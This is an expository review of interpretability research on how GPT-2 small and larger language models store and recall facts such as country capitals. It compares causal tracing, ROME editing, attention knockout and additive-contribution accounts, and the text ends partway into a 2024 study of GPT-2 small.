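# How GPT-2 Small Recalls Facts: What Reverse-Engineering Has and Has Not Explained

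## The model, the task and what counts as an explanation

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", some of that probability goes to "Paris". Training adjusted the model's weights until it predicted web text well, and in the process the weights came to link France with Paris. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn such weights back into algorithms a person can follow. They often study GPT-2 small because it runs on an ordinary laptop and still shows recognisable abilities in English.

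Since 2023, several groups have looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that produce answers of this kind. To judge their results, readers need some knowledge of the model's layout, the few tools the groups share, and how good the best explanations of language models have been so far.

### The layout of GPT-2 small

The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by an MLP layer of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. The heads move information between token positions, and the MLP layers transform the information at each position separately. A vector of 768 numbers represents each position at every layer. According to the web notes *GPT-2 Decoder Language Model*, the training text came from some 8 million web pages linked from Reddit, and OpenAI left out all of Wikipedia, so any facts about capitals in the weights came from other pages.

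Sources give three different parameter counts for the same model. OpenAI first announced 117 million, then found a mistake in its count and corrected the figure to 124 million. Both figures are still in use. The same web notes give 117 million, while *Add note that this is the smallest version of the model*, mathemakitten's edit to the model's page on the Hugging Face hub, gives 124 million. Adding up the weights supports the corrected figure. The token embeddings have 50,257 × 768 weights, or 38.6 million, the position embeddings have 0.8 million, and each of the 12 layers has about 7.1 million, two thirds of them in the MLP, for a total of 124.4 million. *BEAR*, a benchmark of factual knowledge by Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), lists 137 million, probably because its count included the 12 attention masks that the model file stores beside the weights (1,024 × 1,024 entries each, 12.6 million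 together).

The usual picture of how the parts connect is the residual stream, a view that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, take over from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector at each position is a running total. Every head and every MLP layer reads the total and adds something to it. Let the layers run from 0 to 11, and let $x_i^{\ell}$ be the vector at position $i$ on entry to layer $\ell$. One layer then does this:

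$$m_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell} + \sum_{h=0}^{11} \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell,h}(x_1^{\ell},\dots,x_i^{\ell})$$

$$x_i^{\ell+1} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(m_i^{\ell})$$

(The heads and the MLP layer each read a rescaled copy of the total, which the equations leave out. The rescaling step has the name layer normalisation.)

"The capital of France is" has five tokens, each with its own running total. At the start of layer 0, the total at "is" contains only the embeddings of that token and its position. Each of the 12 heads weights all five positions in its own way and adds the information it gathers from them to the total. The MLP layer then passes the new sum through its 3,072 neurons and adds the result. The same steps run in parallel at the other four positions, but heads cannot use information from later positions. The total at "France" can therefore take in "The capital of" but nothing from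 "is". This means the country and the relation can already be combined at the country's own position, which would not be possible in "France's capital is", where the relation comes after the country. After layer 11, the model normalises the total at "is" once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives 50,257 logits, the highest of which is for the model's top prediction for the next token.

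A head does two jobs that are easy to confuse. Its query and key weights fix where it attends, that is, how large a share $a_{ij}$ of its attention goes from position $i$ to position $j$. Its OV matrix fixes what it writes once it attends there:

$$\mathrm{Attn}^{\ell,h}(x_1^{\ell},\dots,x_i^{\ell}) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{\ell}\, W_{OV}^{\ell,h}$$

Two heads can look the same in a plot of attention weights but affect the output differently. Suppose both put 0.7 of their attention on "France" from "is". One head's OV matrix turns the vector for France into something close to the unembedding vector of "Paris". The other head writes the opposite of the unembedding vector of "France", which keeps the model from repeating the word.

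### Three tools on one prompt

All numbers in this subsection are invented, to show what each tool measures.

The logit lens multiplies the running total at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model ended there. Suppose that after layer 5 the total at "is" gives "the" a logit of 9 and "Paris" only 3, and that "Paris" rises to 7 after layer 8 and 11 after layer 11. Layers 6 to 11 may have brought in the answer, or the vector after layer 5 may already have determined it, in a direction that the unembedding matrix does not pick up and that a later MLP layer converts. A low score for "Paris" is therefore close to no evidence that the answer is absent, though a high score is informative. Ferrando and colleagues note that the lens fails to give plausible predictions in some models, and that researchers have responded by training small translation functions to apply before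 the projection.

The same multiplication works on the output of a single head or MLP layer, because the final total is a sum of such outputs. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. It is approximate in GPT-2, where the last layer normalisation rescales the sum before the unembedding. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit changes none of them. Most experiments therefore compare the logit of the right answer with that of a wrong one, for instance "Paris" with "Rome".

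Activation patching needs a second prompt, such as "The capital of Italy is". Suppose the logit of "Paris" is 4 higher than that of "Rome" on the France prompt and 4 lower on the Italy prompt. The experimenter runs the France prompt again, but replaces one head's output at the token "is" with its output from the Italy prompt, then recomputes everything downstream. If the difference drops from 4 to 1.5, the head has a causal effect of 2.5 on the choice between the two cities.

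That is stronger evidence than a readable trace in the lens, but the choice of second prompt limits it. Because both prompts are about capitals, a head that carries "capital" and nothing about the country gives nearly the same output on both. Patching it therefore changes almost nothing, even if the head is essential to the prediction. Some experimenters use zeros or random noise in place of activations from a second prompt, but Ferrando and colleagues warn that this can push the model outside the range of activations it normally produces. They also point out that other components sometimes compensate for a patched one, in which case the measured effect understates what the patched component normally does.

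Path patching separates the routes by which an effect travels. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the study of GPT-2 small used for comparison below, introduced the method. The experimenter holds every other head at its value on the French prompt and lets one head's output from the Italian prompt travel only along chosen routes, for instance to the logits. If the head with a total effect of 2.5 has an effect of 0.4 on this route, most of its influence runs through later heads. For factual recall, it is important that the MLP layers on the route recompute in Wang and colleagues' version, so a head's "direct" effect includes its effect through later MLP layers.

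Measuring a direct effect on the output also doesn't identify its upstream causes. If a head in layer 9 adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", its own OV matrix may be turning France into Paris, or an MLP layer may have written the capital into the position of "France" five layers earlier, leaving the head only to move it to the final position.

### Recall, copying and guessing

The facts considered here consist of a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an attribute (Paris). In factual recall, the prompt names the subject and the relation, and the model supplies the attribute. The attribute does not appear in the prompt, so it must come from the model's weights. If the prompt is "Paris is the capital of France. The capital of France is", the model can copy the answer, so a correct answer is not evidence that the model has stored the fact.

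Guessing is harder to rule out than copying. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because its weights store her birthplace, or because the name looks Swedish. They examined the 1,209 prompts that an influential earlier study had used to explain recall in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. The model completes all of them correctly, but 510 of the completions probably relied on shortcuts such as guessing a birthplace from a name, and for 365 the fact was so obscure that the model had probably not memorised it.

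They count an answer as exact recall only if it is correct and appears among the model's top three for at least five rewordings of the question. The fact must also be popular enough, by Wikipedia page views, for memorisation to be likely. The prompt must give no cue, such as an overlap between subject and answer, a telling personal name, or a phrase that draws the same answer for any subject. Only 191 facts in their pool passed for GPT-2 XL. In the three models they studied (GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2), MLP layers in the middle of the network matter most for exact recall, while late MLP layers at the last position become critical for guesses and shortcuts. They built no such dataset for GPT-2 small, so we can't assume that it recalled a capital just because it answered correctly.

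For capitals, the most likely shortcut is word association. "France" and "Paris" occur together so often that "France" alone may raise the logit of "Paris", whatever the question. A simple control is to keep the country and change the relation. If the model uses the relation, the logit of "Paris" should be well below the top logit after "The currency of France is". Patching experiments usually swap France for Italy, which does not test for this shortcut because word association would also change Paris to Rome.

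Wiland and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much GPT-2 small recalls, using 7,731 facts over 60 relations. For each fact they write one sentence per candidate answer ("The capital of Uganda is Kampala", "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu") and count the model right if it gives the true sentence the highest probability. GPT-2 small is right 13.5% of the time, compared with 4.7% for random choice. On one-to-one relations, such as countries' capitals, it scores 9.4%, compared with 1.7% for random choice. GPT-2 medium scores 19.0% overall, GPT-2 XL 26.2%, and Llama 2 13B, a far larger model from 2023, 66.9%.

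Wiland and colleagues made the benchmark hard on purpose. They balanced the answers and removed subjects whose names give the answer away, after finding that "Antarctica" is correct 72% of the time in the older LAMA benchmark's relation that asks for a place's continent. However, the model chooses from a list of about 23 candidates, which is easier than producing the answer from its whole vocabulary. GPT-2 small may still recall the capital of France despite its score, but the score does mean that the famous facts researchers use in their experiments are the model's best cases. Even on those, its confidence in the right capital tends to be low.

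### A yardstick from the same model

Wang and colleagues produced what they considered the most detailed account of any GPT-2 small behaviour at the time, but the task they studied doesn't require recalling facts. The model is given a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right completion is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, and the mean logit difference is 3.56. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits and found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

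| Class | Heads | Where they attend | What they contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | from each token to the one before it | mark the token after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | from the second "John" to the first | the position of the first "John" |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | from the second "John" to the token after the first | the same position, by another route |
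| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | from the last token to the second "John" | a signal that steers later heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | from the last token to "Mary" | raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover heads | L10H7, L11H10 | from the last token to the names | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | varies | most copy a name; as a group they take over when the name movers are gone |

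Together the heads carry out a three-step algorithm: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, output the one that remains.

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. The more a name mover head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). Wang and colleagues also tested the heads' OV matrices in isolation. They multiplied a name's vector after the first MLP layer by a head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding matrix. The same name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, against less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they patched in outputs from altered sentences and found two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and a weaker one for the name itself. Reversing the position signal alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name on average.

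They then set three criteria for the circuit as a whole. $F$ is the mean logit difference, $M$ is the full model and $C$ is the circuit, with every head outside it fixed at its average output on sentences that contain three unrelated names.

- Faithfulness asks that $F(C)$ come close to $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reaches 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness asks that the two stay close under damage: for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, removing $K$ from the circuit and removing $K$ from the model should have similar results.
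- Minimality asks that every head earn its place. For each head there should be some set $K$ whose removal makes that head matter. All 26 passed, some of them with an effect of barely 1% of the original logit difference.

Completeness is the hardest criterion to meet. When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers from the model, performance fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. An account without the backups would have missed this. Faithfulness does not detect such omissions. A smaller circuit without backup or negative heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, less than that of the full circuit. The full circuit passed the completeness test when they removed heads at random or one class at a time, but failed when they searched step by step for the most damaging set $K$ to remove. The worst gap between circuit and model was then 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit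 difference. (The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) The sets found this way mixed heads from several classes and had no evident interpretation.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, what the MLP layers and layer normalisation contribute, or exactly how the position signal encodes a position. They suggest that the backup heads exist because the model was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but they did not test this. Other circuits also fit the behaviour.

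### Four levels of explanation

"Explained" can mean at least four things, and a study may deliver one without the others.

- Location: which components matter. Patching answers this, within the limits of the chosen prompts.
- Role: what each component does, in words that refer to the text, such as "copies the name it attends to".
- Mechanism: how the weights do it, so that someone could read the role off the matrices without running the prompt.
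- Prediction: whether the account says correctly what the model will do on prompts that its makers did not use to build it.

The evidence for the indirect-object circuit is strong on location, at least for attention heads, and on role for the name movers. The evidence on mechanism is little more than the copying test of the OV matrices. Wang and colleagues list the checks they skipped for lack of time, including whether the query and key weights of the duplicate token heads really compare tokens for identity.

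The account has had mixed success at prediction. If the model discards repeated names, a sentence that also repeats "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues added such a repetition, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. They considered this a success for the account, though they conceded that anyone could have found such sentences without knowing about the circuit. But a model that discarded every repeated name would have no name left to output, and GPT-2 small still answered correctly in more than three quarters of cases.

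In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the circuit on their own sentences with the added words "Mary was happy". The full model preferred the right name about 89% of the time. The isolated circuit did better than the model, which a faithful circuit should not do. The ratio of circuit to model performance was 0.895 on the original sentences, 1.285 with "Mary" twice and 2.586 with "Mary" three times. They traced the excess to the test procedure. Isolating the circuit cuts every path into the duplicate-detecting heads except the one from the second "John", which points the circuit at the name to avoid. When they searched for new circuits on the new sentences, they found all the original heads again, with some added connections, so the original components were right even though the algorithm proposed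 to describe them fails on these sentences.

### Why a fact is harder than a name

In the indirect-object task, the answer is one of two names in the prompt. The model has to choose the right name and copy it, and attention heads are good at both. The prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain the answer, so the weights have to map "France" to "Paris" somewhere between the embedding of "France" and the logits. A head's OV matrix could do this, or an MLP layer, or several of each in small steps.

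Wang and colleagues could leave the MLP layers unexplained because removing any one of them after the first did little harm to performance on their task, although removing all of them after the first destroyed it. An explanation of factual recall has to include these layers, because they hold about 57 million of the model's 124 million parameters, twice as many as the attention heads, and are an obvious place to store facts.

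Reading them is difficult because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that a person could name, such as "this is about France". Two numbers can represent three features if the features' directions in the plane are 120 degrees apart. The features then interfere with each other, so when one is fully active, the readings for the other two are −0.5 instead of 0. This causes little error as long as the three seldom occur together. Ferrando and colleagues cite experiments on toy models in which superposition appeared when features were rare in the training data, and facts about particular countries are rare in that sense. They add that most neurons in real models respond to several apparently unrelated things, which superposition would explain, though a feature can also spread over many neurons even when there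 are enough neurons to go around.

A researcher who searches GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons for the one that stores the capital of France may therefore find none, even if the MLP layers do store it. The fact could be stored as a pattern across hundreds of neurons, each of which also helps store other things.

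## Accounts from larger models, 2022 to 2026

The hypotheses that researchers brought to GPT-2 small came from larger models, chiefly GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 XL, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B. Four studies from 2022 and 2023 supplied most of them. All four split recall into steps at different layers, and often at different token positions. They differ on which components hold the link between a subject and its attribute: the MLP layers at the subject, the attention heads that read from the subject, or the MLP layers at the end of the prompt.

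### Tracing a fact to the middle MLP layers

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs and is a form of activation patching in which the second prompt is a damaged copy of the first.

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The experimenter saves the vector at every position and layer.
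2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of ordinary embeddings. The model loses track of what the subject is, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but at one position $i$ and one layer $\ell$ the experimenter puts back the clean vector $h_i^{\ell}$. The later layers then compute as usual.

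The indirect effect of that vector is the probability it wins back for the correct token $o$, where the star marks the corrupted run:

$$\mathrm{IE}(h_i^{\ell}) = P_{*,\ \text{clean } h_i^{\ell}}[o] - P_{*}[o]$$

Across 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, the probability of the right token averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one, a gap of about 18.6 points. Restoring a single vector at the last token of the subject, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. This early site was the discovery, since the strong effects of vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt were expected because the model computes its prediction from them.

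Restoring a vector doesn't show which component wrote the useful part, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. A single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested the role of the MLP layers by restoring a clean vector at one layer while holding all the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the vector at a low layer no longer had an effect, whereas restoring it at a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such change. A clean vector at a low layer therefore helps only because MLP layers further up process it.

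From this they proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a vector that identifies the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention then copies the result to the last position. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

Some subjects did not fit the average pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last one. The ten-layer windows are also coarse, even for a model of 48 layers. In GPT-2 small, a window of that size would cover almost the whole network. An experimenter would need much narrower windows, which might miss an effect that builds up gradually. Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. They found strong MLP effects at the last subject token in both, though the peaks fell in different layers.

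### Editing a fact does not show where it was

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by rewriting facts, with a method they called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). An MLP layer's second weight matrix $W$ turns a pattern of neuron activations into an output vector. ROME treats it as a lookup table, with the activations as the key and the output as the value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it records the key $k_*$ that the subject produces, averaged over short random contexts, and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the matrix so that the key retrieves the new value:

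$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which activation patterns are common. Its inverse reduces the change along those patterns so that the model keeps its other facts.

In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when the question was reworded. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, the old answer remained more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits around layer 18, near the layers identified by tracing, carried over best to reworded questions. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

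*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested, fact by fact instead of on average, whether tracing results match the layers where edits work best. The researchers traced 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work better in the layers where that fact's tracing effect is strong. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

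ROME scored above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Layer choice then explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Results on GPT-2 XL were similar.

They do not conclude that causal tracing is wrong, because it measures where information about the fact is present during a run, and an edit at another layer can override that information. A successful edit therefore shows that a layer can supply a fact. It is no evidence that the layer supplied the fact before the edit, so the case for the middle MLP layers rests on the tracing alone.

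### Enrichment at the subject, extraction by attention

Causal tracing also does not explain how the model selects one attribute when it has learned many about the same subject. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) follows the information from the subject to the prediction in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, which the paper calls GPT-2.

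Geva and colleagues' main tool, attention knockout, blocks attention from one position to another. To block attention from the last position to the subject, they set the attention scores for the subject's tokens to minus infinity before the model converts scores into weights. Those weights become zero, and the other tokens share the attention. They blocked nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL at a time (five in GPT-J), because information blocked at one layer can cross at the next. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and the largest drop came at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

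They then looked at what the subject's vector contains by the time attention reads it. With the logit lens, they took the 50 highest-scoring tokens at the last subject position and measured the share that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man" at layer 40, the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger", "comics" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Zeroing ten early MLP layers at that position reduced it by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers. Geva and colleagues call this buildup of related information subject enrichment. It fits Meng and colleagues' proposal, except that it gives early layers a larger role.

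The last step is extraction. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction event whenever the output of an attention layer at the last position, read through the logit lens, had the model's final answer as its top token. This happened in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts, and the same test on MLP layers gave 31.3%. Attention did more than pass along an answer already on top: at the subject's position the answer ranked about 1,000th on average. (A few very low ranks could dominate that mean.)

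Copying heads would be enough if the MLP layers had already done the lookup. To see whether heads also store facts, Geva and colleagues examined the weights without running a prompt. For a subject token with embedding $e_s$ and an attribute token with embedding $e_a$, a head with OV matrix $W_{OV}$ gives the score

$$G(s,a) = e_s\, W_{OV}\, e_a^{T}$$

A head counted as encoding a subject-attribute pair if the attribute was among the ten highest-scoring tokens for any token of the subject. At least one head passed this test in 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. The pairs in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45.

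That is direct evidence of subject–attribute links in attention weights, but no head passed in about 70% of the events in GPT-2 XL. The test uses raw embeddings, whereas real heads read enriched vectors, so a head could fail the test and still extract the attribute. A head could also pass without storing the link. If its OV matrix merely copies, the top tokens for "France" will be those with embeddings closest to that of "France", and "Paris" may be one of them because the embeddings hold the link.

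The percentages for GPT-2 XL mix recall with guessing, because they come from the same prompts in which Saynova and colleagues found many probable shortcuts.

### From "Poland" to "Warsaw" at the last position

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) gives a different account. The researchers showed models one worked example, a question about France's capital with its answer, and then asked for the capital of Poland. They used the logit lens to read the last position after every layer. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, the top token was "Poland" from layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end.

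They call the two stages argument formation, in which the model brings the country to the last position, and function application, in which it turns the country into its capital. The MLP layer usually made this change about two thirds of the way through the network. They also plotted the stages for GPT-2 small, large and XL, GPT-J and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, and saw them in most models, more clearly in the deeper ones.

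The central experiment, however, is on GPT-2 medium alone. They saved the output of the layer-19 MLP on the Poland prompt, a vector they call $o_{city}$. Then they ran the model on a nonsense prompt that makes it predict a country ("table mug free China table mug free China table mug free") and replaced the MLP outputs of the last six layers with that vector. "Beijing" became the top prediction. Over all countries, the correct capital moved from around 10th place to 3rd and became the top token 21.3% of the time. The vector had no effect in about 37% of cases. In GPT-J, the same procedure had only a weak effect on capitals.

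The arithmetic has a consequence for where the fact is. Let $x$ be the vector that represents China and $u$ the unembedding vector of each city. Leaving aside layer normalisation and the remaining attention layers, the model's preference for Beijing over Warsaw after the addition is

$$(u_{Beijing}-u_{Warsaw})\cdot(x+o_{city}) = (u_{Beijing}-u_{Warsaw})\cdot x + (u_{Beijing}-u_{Warsaw})\cdot o_{city}$$

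The last term is the same whichever country the prompt names, so it can raise all capitals at once but cannot favour Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland. Only $x$ differs between the two cases, so the link between a country and its capital must already lie in how the country's vector relates to the city's. To the extent that $o_{city}$ works, then, the late MLP layers supply the general concept of a capital rather than the particular city. The MLP layer may also add something specific to Poland when the prompt names Poland, but a transplant to the China prompt can't reveal this.

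Merullo and colleagues also removed MLP layers from each model, starting at the top. In all six models, accuracy fell much faster when the model had to recall the capital than when the prompt contained it, so recall depends on the late MLP layers more than copying does. But the mechanism appears to cover only one-to-one relations. When the task was to name a country's official language, which many countries share, the country never became the top-ranked token at the last position.

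### Contributions that add up

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) worked mainly on Pythia-2.8B, with 106 handwritten prompts over ten relations. They split each head's direct effect on the logits by the token it came from, and found four kinds of contribution at the end of the prompt rather than a single decisive step.

- Subject heads read from the subject and raise things associated with it, whatever the question is. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still raises "basketball".
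- Relation heads read from the relation and raise many answers of the right type, with no preference for the correct one.
- Mixed heads attend to both and do both jobs.
- MLP layers at the last position raise many answers of the right type, again without favouring the correct one.

Their example is "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The numbers below are invented to show how such contributions can combine.

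| Contribution to the logit | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 3.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 2.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Mixed heads | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| MLP layers | 1.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 9.0 | 7.0 | 6.5 |

Italy has the highest total, although it is not on top in any row, because it is the only candidate that fits both the subject and the relation. Without the subject heads the answer would be Spain, and without the relation heads it would be Rome. The ranks that Chughtai and colleagues measured in Pythia-2.8B look like the result of such a sum, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

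This may explain some of the prompts in which Geva and colleagues found no extraction event. They counted an attention layer only if the answer was its top token, so a layer that ranked Rome first and Italy second would not count, even though it helps make Italy the model's final answer.

The additive account also reveals a weakness in measuring logit differences, since anything that raises the logits of both answers equally cancels out. Chughtai and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues' score for the indirect-object circuit therefore does not explain why the model predicts a name at all. Similarly, subtracting the logit of "Rome" from that of "Paris" hides every component that raises the logits of all capitals equally.

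They do not establish how much each kind of contribution matters. They separate the kinds at a tenfold ratio of subject effect to relation effect, a cutoff they admit is somewhat arbitrary. They found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and other Pythia models, but examined those models only briefly.

### Do heads or MLP layers hold the association?

| Study | Main model | What links subject and attribute | Late MLP layers at the last position |
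|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | middle MLP layers at the subject | no special role |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | early MLP layers at the subject, and often the weights of late heads | extract the answer in a minority of prompts |
| Merullo and colleagues | GPT-2 medium | late MLP layers at the last position | turn the country into the capital |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | the enriched subject, read out by subject and mixed heads | raise all answers of the right type |

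In three of the four accounts, MLP layers enrich the subject and attention then carries the result to the end of the prompt. Chughtai and colleagues took the enrichment as given from earlier work and studied what happens after it. Their subject heads can therefore write "Italy" without storing anything about the Colosseum, if an MLP layer has already written "Italy" into the subject's vector in a form that the head translates for the output. Of the tests in these papers, only Geva and colleagues' test on raw embeddings could show a head supplying the link on its own, and it did so in fewer than a third of extraction events in GPT-2 XL. The evidence suggests that MLP layers are the main store of facts in these models and that heads hold a share whose size nobody has established.

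The sharper conflict is over the late MLP layers. Merullo and colleagues say these layers retrieve the capital, whereas Chughtai and colleagues say they don't boost it more than other capitals. If $o_{city}$ mostly raises the scores of capitals in general, their results are compatible, and they disagree over the meaning of "retrieve".

Some of the difference may also be real. Merullo and colleagues speculate that when a model has not been able to enrich the country, it copies the bare country to the last position and only then applies the function. This fits Saynova and colleagues' finding that late MLP layers at the last position matter most when a model guesses. A model might therefore use both routes, depending on how well it has learned the fact.

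### How far the accounts transfer

All the main results above come from GPT-style models of 2019 to 2023. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models. They found that Qwen-based models are an exception to the earlier pattern, because attention in their earliest layers contributes more to recall than the MLP layers do.

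Meng and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2022, when they traced GPT-J and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) and found stronger effects of early attention at the last subject token than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that attention weights may store more of the facts in these models, or that a model with fewer layers may have to gather the tokens of a name like "Space Needle" in one or two early steps. Either could explain a large causal effect of early attention, so the Qwen result alone does not show that the attention heads store the facts.

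Other work has extended the MLP account with less caution. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an overview, still places factual recall primarily in the MLP layers and illustrates this with a single weight connecting a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature. This is a simplification, because superposition would spread both features over many neurons. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba-2.8B, which is not a transformer. Given Hase and colleagues' results, however, a successful edit is weak evidence that Mamba and transformers store facts in the same place.

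A model's size may affect how it recalls facts as much as its family does. GPT-2 small shares its design and training data with GPT-2 XL, but it has a quarter of the layers and recalls far fewer facts. An account that holds for XL is therefore only a reasonable starting guess for the small model.

### What they predict for GPT-2 small

Scaling the layer numbers to a 12-layer model gives rough predictions for "The capital of France is".

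- If Meng and colleagues are right, restoring the MLP outputs at "France" around layer 4 should bring back much of the lost probability of "Paris". Early attention should matter little, because "France" is a single token and the model has no name to assemble.
- On Geva and colleagues' account, "Paris" should become readable at "France" along with other attributes such as "French" and "Europe". Blocking attention from "is" to "France" should do the most harm in the upper half of the network, and some heads in layers 6 to 11 should write "Paris" directly.
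- On Merullo and colleagues' account, the top token at "is" should be "France" first and "Paris" later, with an MLP layer making the switch somewhere around layers 8 to 10. Researchers tested this in GPT-2 small in 2024.
- If contributions add up as they do in Pythia-2.8B, some heads should raise "Paris" even after "The currency of France is", while others raise "Rome" and "Berlin" after "The capital of France is". Removing any one kind should weaken the answer without always changing it.

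The most informative measurement is what the late heads write when they attend to "France". If they write "Paris", the lookup happened either at the subject or in the heads' own weights, and repeating the measurement with the MLP outputs at "France" removed would distinguish the two. If they write "France", the later MLP layers still have to produce "Paris" from it.

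## The attention heads that carry the country to the end of the prompt (2024)

Lv and colleagues made this measurement on GPT-2 small in a March 2024 study, revised that May. They found that the most influential late heads mainly write the country's own name, and that the capital overtakes it one layer later. This fits Merullo and colleagues' two stages, in which the model first brings the country to the last position and then turns it into the capital. But one head, L9H8, also writes some capitals, so part of the lookup may happen inside an attention head.

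### Fifteen countries in fifteen sentences

The data pair each of 15 countries with each of 15 sentence templates, which gives 225 prompts. The countries are China, the USA, Russia, England, France, Japan, Italy, Canada, Australia, Spain, Egypt, Portugal, Austria, Greece and Thailand. Typical templates are "It's crucial to know that the capital of X is", "Don't forget, the capital of X is" and "According to the textbook, the capital of X is".

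The 225 prompts are closer to 15 cases with 15 lead-ins each than to 225 independent tests, because every template ends in "the capital of X is" and only the words before that change. The capitals are also all famous. Canada and Australia could have helped test whether the model relies on word association, since its training data probably mentions Toronto and Sydney more often than Ottawa and Canberra, but the published probabilities are averages over all the countries.

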